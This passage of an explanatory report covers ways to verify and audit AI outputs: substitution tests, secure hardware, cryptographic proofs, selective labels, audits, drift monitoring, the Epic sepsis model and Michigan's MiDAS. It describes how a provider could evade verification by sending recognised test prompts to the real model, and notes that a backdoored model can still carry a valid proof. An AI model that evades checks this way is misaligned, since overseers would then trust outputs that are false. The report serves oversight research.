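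Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its quantized version's were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For smaller models, the power of the equality test was usually close to 5%, about the same as flagging 5% of services at random. A provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise test prompts and send those to the real model.

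Honest providers also differ from one another, for example in how much randomness they allow. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) account for this by scoring how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, adjusting for the randomness of the whole batch, and counting the answers that remain very improbable. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from other models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings. But the chance of detection never exceeded 7% for long answers from one deployment of the advertised model's previous release.

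Two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had no power to detect 10% substitution once the researchers calibrated them to the same range of honest settings. The researchers adapted these tests themselves, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. Their own test needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on models like ChatGPT.

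For such models, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. They tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In trials with known models, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap. The researchers treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

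A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Fingerprinting identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

These tests are of limited use to the insurer. Its model returns only one or two words, too little text to analyse, and the provider may treat longer test prompts differently. A test also assesses the service as a whole. If a substitute model produced 39 of the insurer's 392 "cancelled" outputs, the test would not show which ones. The insurer needs evidence attached to each output to identify them.

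### Secure hardware

One source of such evidence is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and so from the computer's owner. It can issue a signed statement, or *attestation*, about the program it ran:

1. The insurer records a hash of the agreed program and weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit.
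2. When the provider starts the program, the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement also covers the notices and the output.
4. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.

This method is fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in how well the isolation works, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements. Some large systems use secure hardware despite this risk. According to Allen and colleagues, it helps to assemble nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum.

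### Re-execution by a challenger

Alternatively, someone else can run the model again. The provider posts its output along with a hash of the calculation's state after each step. A challenger who gets a different result doesn't have to persuade a referee to repeat the whole calculation:

1. The referee compares the two parties' hashes at the halfway point.
2. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half.
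3. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains.
4. The referee carries out that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The referee performs only one step, so it can be a smart contract. The insurer has to trust that at least one honest party will check the output before the deadline. That party needs the model's weights, and *zkComposer* (2026) notes that users cannot rerun a model whose weights are secret. The challenge tests only whether the provider did the calculation correctly, and the answer may be false even if the provider did.

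Honest parties can also disagree, because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they process together. If "cancelled" and "not cancelled" have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. In a longer answer, one changed token can change every token after it.

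Some developers deal with this by making the order of operations the same on every machine. TOPLOC, a system from 2025, instead stores a compact record of some activations, and a checker that has the model accepts small deviations from that record. The check is therefore statistical, and a substitute that stays within the tolerance would pass.

Solberg instead replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance, so every machine must get the same result. But this version is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most probable next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The effect on finished answers seems smaller, since two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The insurer would still have to measure the whole-number version's accuracy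 on its own flights.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip or second run. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing them later. It then expresses the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, with lookup tables for functions that are hard to write that way. Finally, it produces a proof that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the committed weights. The insurer can check the proof without the weights.

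Neural networks mostly add up products, so many of these proofs use *sumcheck*, a procedure for checking a long sum without computing all of it. For example, the provider might claim that the four values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 9.

1. The provider adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 7x + 1. The insurer tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
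2. The insurer picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The provider sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10. For y = 0 and y = 1, this gives 10 + 26 = 36, as it should.
3. The insurer picks a random y, say 3, for which 16y + 10 is 58. It computes g(5, 3) itself and also gets 58.

The insurer has computed g once instead of four times. With 30 variables, one computation would replace about a billion. A provider that falsely claimed a sum of 10 would have to send a different first formula, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula gives a wrong value for almost any x the insurer picks. The provider then has to justify that wrong value in the next round, and the last check almost certainly fails. In practice, software derives the random numbers from a hash of the earlier messages, so the provider can send the whole proof as one file.

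Producing a proof takes much more computation than running the model. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, which proof systems can't use directly, and that the proof must account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's system has to commit to about 600 billion numbers.

Generating proofs has nevertheless become fast enough to be practical for some uses. The table shows figures from Solberg, Xia and colleagues, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), converted to seconds per token.

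| Proof system | Model | Weights | Proving time per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 s | Xia and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 150 s | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| zkLLM | A 13-billion-weight model | 13 billion | 0.39 s | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 s | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.023 s | Solberg |
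| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are used per token | 0.009 s | Solberg |

The hardware, text lengths and security levels differ, and most of the figures come from the systems' own developers. Attestable's comes from a company blog post. Text length alone can greatly change the time per token, because much of the proving time is fixed. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for DeepProve to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model, or 6.5 seconds per token. Going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the total time by only about 1.8.

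Solberg's system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes. The proof cost 6.4 cents. If each of the insurer's 10,000 requests were that long, proving them all would cost about $640 and keep one processor busy for 11 days. The insurer could easily afford 6.4 cents per policy.

The proofs have other drawbacks. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, far too large for a smart contract, and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. It also reveals some information about the calculation. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak secret weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models with public weights. A lighter method, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof of about 3.4 MB discloses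 model weights as well as the activations along a path through the network. In the same paper's tests, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion weights.

FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, keeps the weights secret and has smaller proofs, at about 19 MB. According to Solberg, it proves only one token of the answer by default. That could be enough for an insurer whose model answers "cancelled" or "not cancelled". For longer answers, an optional check covers every token, but it cannot detect whether the provider left out the end. If the model wrote "the airline cancelled flight 418 at noon but reinstated it at two", a provider could cut the sentence after "noon" and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover the point at which the model stopped.

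### Proofs of where data came from

A proof that the model ran correctly on the notices doesn't show where they came from, and the insurer also wants to know that they came from the airline's website. The encrypted connection to a website doesn't provide that evidence to third parties. The visitor and the site share the keys that protect the data, so a visitor could invent a page and protect it with the same keys.

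Town Crier, an oracle system from 2016, solves this with secure hardware. A program in a trusted execution environment opens the connection, retrieves the page and signs it. DECO, a later system, splits the visitor's keys between the visitor and a verifier until the page has arrived, so the visitor can't forge the page. The visitor can then prove a single fact about the page, such as flight 418's status, without revealing the rest.

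Both systems, like Oraclize's proofs of origin, prove only that a certain site served certain data, which may still be wrong or out of date.

### The cognitive oracle

In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) combine a proof of a model's calculation with an explanation that a jury can use in a dispute. In their example, a landowner earns carbon credits for keeping land planted. The landowner submits a satellite image signed by a trusted source, and a small neural network compares it with an earlier one and outputs a score. A score above 0.5 means the vegetation has grown or stayed the same. A smart contract checks a short proof that the network with the committed weights produced the score.

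The team at Politecnico di Milano tested two networks, each with lower and higher numerical precision.

| Weights in the network | Precision | Processor time to prove | Size of the key needed to prove | Fee to check the proof on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 463 | Lower | 57 s | 0.9 GB | 0.005 ether |
| 463 | Higher | 1,097 s | 18 GB | 0.007 ether |
| 23,365 | Lower | 1,085 s | 20 GB | 0.005 ether |
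| 23,365 | Higher | 1,895 s | 32 GB | 0.008 ether |

These networks are tiny, and the larger one has less than a millionth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B. But Esposito and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop, and their proofs are small enough for a smart contract to check. The fee for checking a proof hardly depends on the size of the network.

In the test case, the second image showed fewer plants than the first. The larger network correctly gave a score of 0.07. The smaller one gave 0.60, so it wrongly classified the vegetation as intact. Its proof was still valid, and a contract that relied on it would have issued the credits. The researchers were not aiming for accuracy, but the case shows that a valid proof can accompany a false output.

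The public part of their prototype's proof contains the score but not the image's hash or the request number, which a contract would also need. A landowner could therefore reuse a proof made for a different image. The researchers write that a real system would have to include both the hash and the request number.

If someone disputes a score, the jury can ask for an explanation. The program covers different parts of the image, records how the score changes, and maps the regions that mattered most. This takes about 4 seconds, but proving that the program followed the method takes over two hours of processor time, mostly to combine several proofs into one. Each juror saves only about 3.5 seconds by checking the proof instead of producing the map, so the proof would save time overall only if more than about 2,250 jurors checked it. The researchers consider this impractical. Even with a proof,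 the map would have the usual weaknesses of feature attribution.

### Valid proofs of false cancellations

If the insurer obtained a proof for each of its 10,000 outputs, it would still make 196 false payouts and miss 4 that were due, because the agreed model makes those errors even when it runs correctly. The insurer could prove that the airline published the noon notice, that the agreed model processed it and that every calculation was exact, and still pay for a flight that departed. If the agreed model contained a backdoor, the proof would confirm that the backdoored model had run.

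A dishonest insurer could also run the model ten times with different random numbers and keep the one answer that lets it refuse a claim, and that answer would still have a valid proof. Sable limits this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. The insurer could still change the prompt or leave out a notice and try again. To prevent that, the policy could fix the prompt and sources in advance and allow only one numbered request per flight.

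The proofs rule out the possibility that another model produced the output or that somebody altered it afterwards. The accuracy the insurer measured therefore applies to the model in use, provided the flights are similar to those in the test. The provider can't blame a false output on a different version, and the insurer can't claim that the model gave another answer. A proof could also cover a probe's score, so the insurer wouldn't have to trust the provider to report it correctly.

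Proofs are also useful for investigating errors later. By then, the provider may have replaced the model or closed down, as four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had done. A stored proof remains valid, and anyone can check it without the provider's help. The insurer must also keep the notices, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. To test what the model would have output for different notices, it needs an archived copy of the weights. If the airport's records later show that flight 418 departed, an auditor can then establish whether the error came from the notices or the model.

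## How are errors found after the decisions have been carried out?

Somebody must discover that flight 418 departed before an auditor can trace the false "cancelled" to the notices or the model. The insurer has a reason to look for such errors because each one cost it $300, and it can start from the payment. A wrongly refused claim gives it no starting point unless the passenger complains or appeals.

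Statisticians call the verified truth about a case its *label*. Labels are *selective* if people learn the truth only for cases they decided one way. Suppose the insurer investigates all 392 payouts and none of the refusals, and correctly finds 196 real cancellations and 196 false triggers. If it then calculates what share of real cancellations its model catches, it gets 100%, because it knows only about the cancellations the model reported. The true share is 98%, and the insurer would still get 100% if the model had missed half of the real cancellations.

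### Bail decisions

The best-known research on selective labels concerns American judges, who decide whether defendants can go home before trial. Courts want to predict which defendants will fail to appear. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, someone who cannot pay bail may stay in jail and so has no chance to miss the trial. The judge's decision therefore hides the outcome the model is supposed to predict. This problem is worse than the insurer's because airport records cover refused claims as well as paid ones, while no record shows what a jailed defendant would have done.

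An invented example shows how this distorts measured accuracy. A court has 100 defendants of the same age with the same criminal record. Fifty of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the judge can see but the court's database doesn't record. If released, 10% of those with relatives there and 50% of the others would miss their trial. The judge releases only the 50 with relatives, and 5 miss their trial. A model that gives every defendant with this record a 10% risk looks perfectly calibrated. But if the court relied on the model and released all 100 defendants, 30 would miss their trial.

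A researcher who has only the database knows that 5 of the 50 released defendants missed their trial but knows nothing about the other 50, so the total for all 100 could be anywhere from 5 to 55. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for cases where the judge saw more than the algorithm. It can give a single figure only by assuming that the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome among defendants with the same recorded data, and that every defendant had some chance of release. The first assumption is false in the example.

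Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a way to compare a model with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Their method, *contraction*, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. With invented numbers, it works like this:

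1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their trial.
2. The researchers rank those 90 by the model's predicted risk and remove the 10 with the highest risk, as if the model had jailed them. Suppose 6 of these 10 missed their trial.
3. That leaves 80 released defendants, 12 of whom missed their trial.
4. A strict judge also released 80 of 100 defendants, but 15 of them missed their trial. At the same release rate, the model does better.

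Every outcome in this calculation is known, because the model only removes people from a group that a judge released. The comparison is therefore fair even if the judges noticed things that aren't in the database. But it can't show what would happen if a model released people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. D'Amour writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since clarified and improved such heuristics and tried their methods on real criminal justice decisions.

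Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also relied on differences in leniency between judges. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants their algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. Stricter judges jailed more people but did not start with the riskiest. If they had, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing about half as many additional people.

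When an automated system applies one rule to everyone, there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only after approving the loan, so to find wrong refusals it would have to approve a few randomly chosen applications that its rule would refuse. The insurer's task is easier because it can check some of its refusals.

### How many random audits are enough?

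If the insurer can download the airport's records for every flight, it should compare all 10,000 outputs with them. Sampling matters when each check takes a person's time, so suppose an employee has to phone the airport about each flight.

Ten random audits of the 392 payouts are almost certain to find a false one. Half the payouts are false, so the chance that all ten audited payouts are correct is less than 1 in 1,000. The 9,608 refusals include only 4 false blocks. Three hundred random audits would cover about 3% of the refusals, so each false block would have a 97% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all four would be 0.97⁴, or about 88%. The insurer would therefore make 30 times as many phone calls for a 12% chance of finding any false block. For a 95% chance, it would have to check more than 5,000 refusals.

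Random audits that find no errors still put an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random audits all find correct outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, by which the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence if *n* random audits find no errors. The bank that tested its loan classifier on 3,000 ordinary applications used the same arithmetic. If the audits find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

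After auditing 300 refusals and finding no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its refusals are false. However, 1% of 9,608 refusals is 96 passengers. The insurer made 196 correct payouts, so 96 false refusals would mean that about a third of the passengers who were due money didn't get it. The insurer should therefore compare the limit of 96 with the number of real cancellations, which is much smaller than the number of refusals.

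### Auditing suspicious cases more often

The insurer can find more false blocks with the same number of calls by concentrating on suspicious refusals, such as those where several models disagreed or the search found no notice about the flight. Suppose 608 refusals are suspicious and contain three of the four false blocks, while the other 9,000 contain one. If the insurer audits half of the suspicious refusals and 1% of the others, 394 in total, its chance of finding at least one false block is about 88%, compared with 15% for 394 audits chosen at random.

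However, the error rate among the audited cases no longer matches the rate among all refusals. On average, this audit finds 1.51 errors in 394 checks, a rate of 0.38%, when the true rate is 0.04%. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each error found as 1 divided by the chance that the insurer would audit that case. An error among the suspicious refusals, which have a 1 in 2 chance of being audited, counts as 2. An error among the others, which have a 1 in 100 chance, counts as 100. The average estimate is then 1.5 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4 errors, which is the true number.

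A single audit's estimate can still be far off. In 99 audits out of 100, the audit will miss the one false block among the 9,000 ordinary refusals, and the estimate will be 0, 2, 4 or 6, depending on how many of the three suspicious false blocks it finds. In the remaining audit, it will find the false block among the ordinary refusals and produce an estimate of 100 or more. Checking more ordinary refusals would make the estimate steadier but leave fewer calls for the suspicious ones. An insurer that mainly wants to find and pay the affected passengers may reasonably accept a rough estimate.

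The weights are reliable here because the insurer chose the probabilities itself. When people use their judgement to decide what to check, researchers have to estimate those probabilities from recorded data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting neurological recovery, warns that such estimates are hard to justify if who gets a label depends on the same judgements the model is meant to support, or if doctors reacted to something at the bedside that nobody recorded. The paper uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and relies on experts' estimates of what would have happened to the others.

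Weighting also fails if some cases have no chance of an audit, because no weight can make up for a group missing from the sample. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common when human decisions produce the labels. For example, some defendants may not be eligible for bail. It proposes filling the gap by assuming that experts are right about the cases they consistently reject. This could work for experienced doctors, but it would be risky for an insurer's models, given that Kota's three models agreed on 114 wrong answers.

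### Correcting an estimate with a few checked cases

The insurer may also want to know how many flights airlines really cancelled, so that it can set aside the right amount of money. Counting the model's outputs is cheap but gives the wrong total. Checking flights by phone gives an unbiased figure, but an imprecise one if the sample is small. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as

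estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here *f(X)* is the model's output for a flight (1 for "cancelled", 0 for "not cancelled"), and *Y* is the verified truth, coded the same way. The first sum covers *N* unverified flights. The second covers *n* randomly chosen flights that the insurer has verified, and measures how far the model's outputs are from the truth on average.

In the month with a strike, airlines cancel 20% of flights. The model outputs "cancelled" for 2,120 of 10,000 unverified flights, or 21.2%. The insurer verifies another 500 flights and finds 8 false "cancelled" outputs and 2 false "not cancelled" ones. The correction is (2 − 8) / 500 = −1.2%, so the estimated cancellation rate is 21.2% − 1.2% = 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points. Using only the 500 verified flights, the margin would be ±3.5 points, and the insurer would have to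 verify about 2,800 flights to reduce it to ±1.5.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, though a bad model makes them wider. The method could also correct the biased accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues found when one model graded another, if people verify a random sample of the grades.

Even an accurate model may not reduce the margin of error. In an ordinary month, 2% of flights are cancelled, and the model's errors are about as common as the cancellations. Combining its outputs with 500 verified flights gives a margin of about ±1.3 points, slightly worse than the ±1.2 points from the verified flights alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this weakness in the original method and fixes it by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model. In the example, the best adjustment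 is to multiply the model's outputs by about 0.48, because only half of the "cancelled" outputs are true. This reduces the margin to about ±0.9 points.

All of this depends on the insurer choosing at random which flights to verify. If it verified only payouts, it would find that half were false, but it would find no missed cancellations. The correction would be −50%, so the insurer would estimate that airlines had cancelled an impossible −46% of flights.

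### Noticing when a model gets worse

A single audit measures a model's error rate over one period, but the rate can rise later, for example because airlines change how they publish notices. If the insurer tested each week for a rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year would be 93%, even if the error rate stayed the same.

A *sequential test* avoids this by combining the evidence so that the insurer can check it after every audit. In one simple version, a 2% error rate is acceptable and 5% is not. The insurer starts with a score of 1 and audits randomly chosen outputs. After each false output, it multiplies the score by 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5. After each true output, it multiplies the score by 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. If the score reaches 20, it raises the alarm.

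As long as the error rate is 2%, the score stays about the same on average, because 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.97 is about 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the insurer continues. If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm typically comes after around 180 audits, and at 10%, after around 50. However, many correct outputs in a row bring the score close to zero, which delays the alarm if the model gets worse later. The insurer could start a new score every few months, but each new score adds another chance of a false alarm.

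*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops more general tests of this kind. The tests use *confidence sequences*, which are ranges for the error rate that hold at all times at once, so checking them often doesn't cause more false alarms. The paper's main argument is that a warning system should react to a rise in errors and ignore harmless changes.

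Many monitoring systems compare a model's new inputs with its old ones, which requires no audits but is a poor substitute for them. If an airline redesigns its notices, every input looks different, but the model may process them just as well. During a strike, the inputs also change a great deal, yet the precision of the model's "cancelled" outputs rises. If an airline starts to reinstate more flights in the afternoon, its noon notices look exactly as before, but more of the payouts are false. A change in the inputs is still a good reason to do some extra audits.

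### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals provide one of the clearest examples of errors found only after a model was in wide use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts medical staff if the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

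In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that only 12% of the alerts were right. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation.

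Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based partly on that order may come too late to help.

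The Michigan result was not isolated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

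Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To make the results comparable, the researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

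| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score (0 to 100) | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. Even with the new version, only roughly a quarter or fewer of the flagged visits did. The sites' thresholds differ so much that Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

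The new figures also have a selective labels problem. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis counted as no sepsis. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count the model needs to give a reliable score.

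As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Screening benefit payments

Governments now use similar models to decide which benefit payments to check. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still decide each claim. The department says its review programme has already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error, which means many people with correct claims go through an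 intrusive review.

The £1.7 billion and the 21% describe the whole review programme and cover only the claims that staff reviewed, so neither figure measures the new model's accuracy. To find out whether the model helps, the department could also review a random sample of claims. If reviews found errors in 30% of the claims that the model selected and in 20% of randomly chosen ones, the model would be better than chance at selecting claims with errors. The random sample would also show how many errors the model misses.

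A random sample would also be useful for training. The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants both have errors in 10% of their claims, but an earlier tool sent 200 people from the first group for review and 100 from the second. Staff would find about 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A new model trained on those records, with every unreviewed claim counted as correct, would learn to predict twice as many errors in the first group.

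The US federal government penalises states that make too many payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Marketplace, drawing on Rebecca Plevin's reporting for Proof News, says that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. These checks come earlier than the British reviews, which could spare families from having to repay money later.

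A state could judge such a system by the number of mistakes it flags, but that number includes false alarms. Comparing payment errors before and after the state introduces the system would be better but could still mislead. If staff respond to a false alarm by refusing an eligible family, there is no payment to check. Payment errors might therefore fall while wrongful refusals rise, so the state would also need to audit a random sample of refused applications.

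## Can the people affected expose a false output?

Random audits would probably miss the insurer's four false blocks, but the four passengers affected already know that the airline cancelled their flights. If they object, the insurer can find its errors at almost no cost and without anyone having to understand the model.

A challenge can expose a false output only under three conditions. The passenger must learn of the refusal while she can still object. She also needs a reason specific enough to contest. "Your claim does not qualify" gives her nothing to answer, but if the insurer writes that flight 418 departed at 14:10, she can send it the airline's cancellation message. Finally, the remedy must be worth the effort, because few people will spend weeks on forms to recover $300.

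The losses at each stage compound. If 60% of wrongly refused passengers learn of the refusal, half of those get a usable reason, and 40% of those object, only 12% of the false blocks lead to an objection. With four false blocks, the insurer would have a 60% chance of hearing about none of them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, describes how a fully automated case proceeded:

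1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with employers' wage records and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. It applied the agency's "logic trees", which were fixed if-then rules. A missing reply counted as intentional fraud. So did certain answers, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
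4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also take money from the claimant's wages.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its programming could not determine whether someone had intended to mislead the agency, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. Anyone who read the logic trees could have noticed this. Stephen Geskey, an attorney who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The opacity was institutional, because the agency had readable rules but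 didn't explain them to the people it accused. This is closer to secrecy, Burrell's first source of opacity, than to anything in machine learning.

A claimant could easily have refuted an accusation based on one of the rules, which averaged wages over a quarter. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. Suppose a man earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, his wages come to $400 a week, so he appears to have hidden $400 in each of those eight weeks. He could clear himself with a few payslips, but only if he knew what the agency suspected.

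In another opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the questionnaires left out the grounds for suspicion and that some went to dormant online accounts. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to check for messages. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to state clearly that the questionnaire concerned fraud and to include the amounts at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

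Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire arrived in her online account ten months after her benefits had ended. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire and notices went to an old address. The record of her case shows that the automated system moved it from one stage to the next within seconds, late in the evening. The state then took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS had no way to determine whether it was.

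The courts have not settled whether this procedure was lawful. The district court found that the questionnaires did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. But in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed through several levels before the state took any money. They did not decide whether the forms violated the constitution. Even several levels of appeal expose few errors if people first hear of the accusation after the 30 days are over.

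### What the 93% and the 70% count

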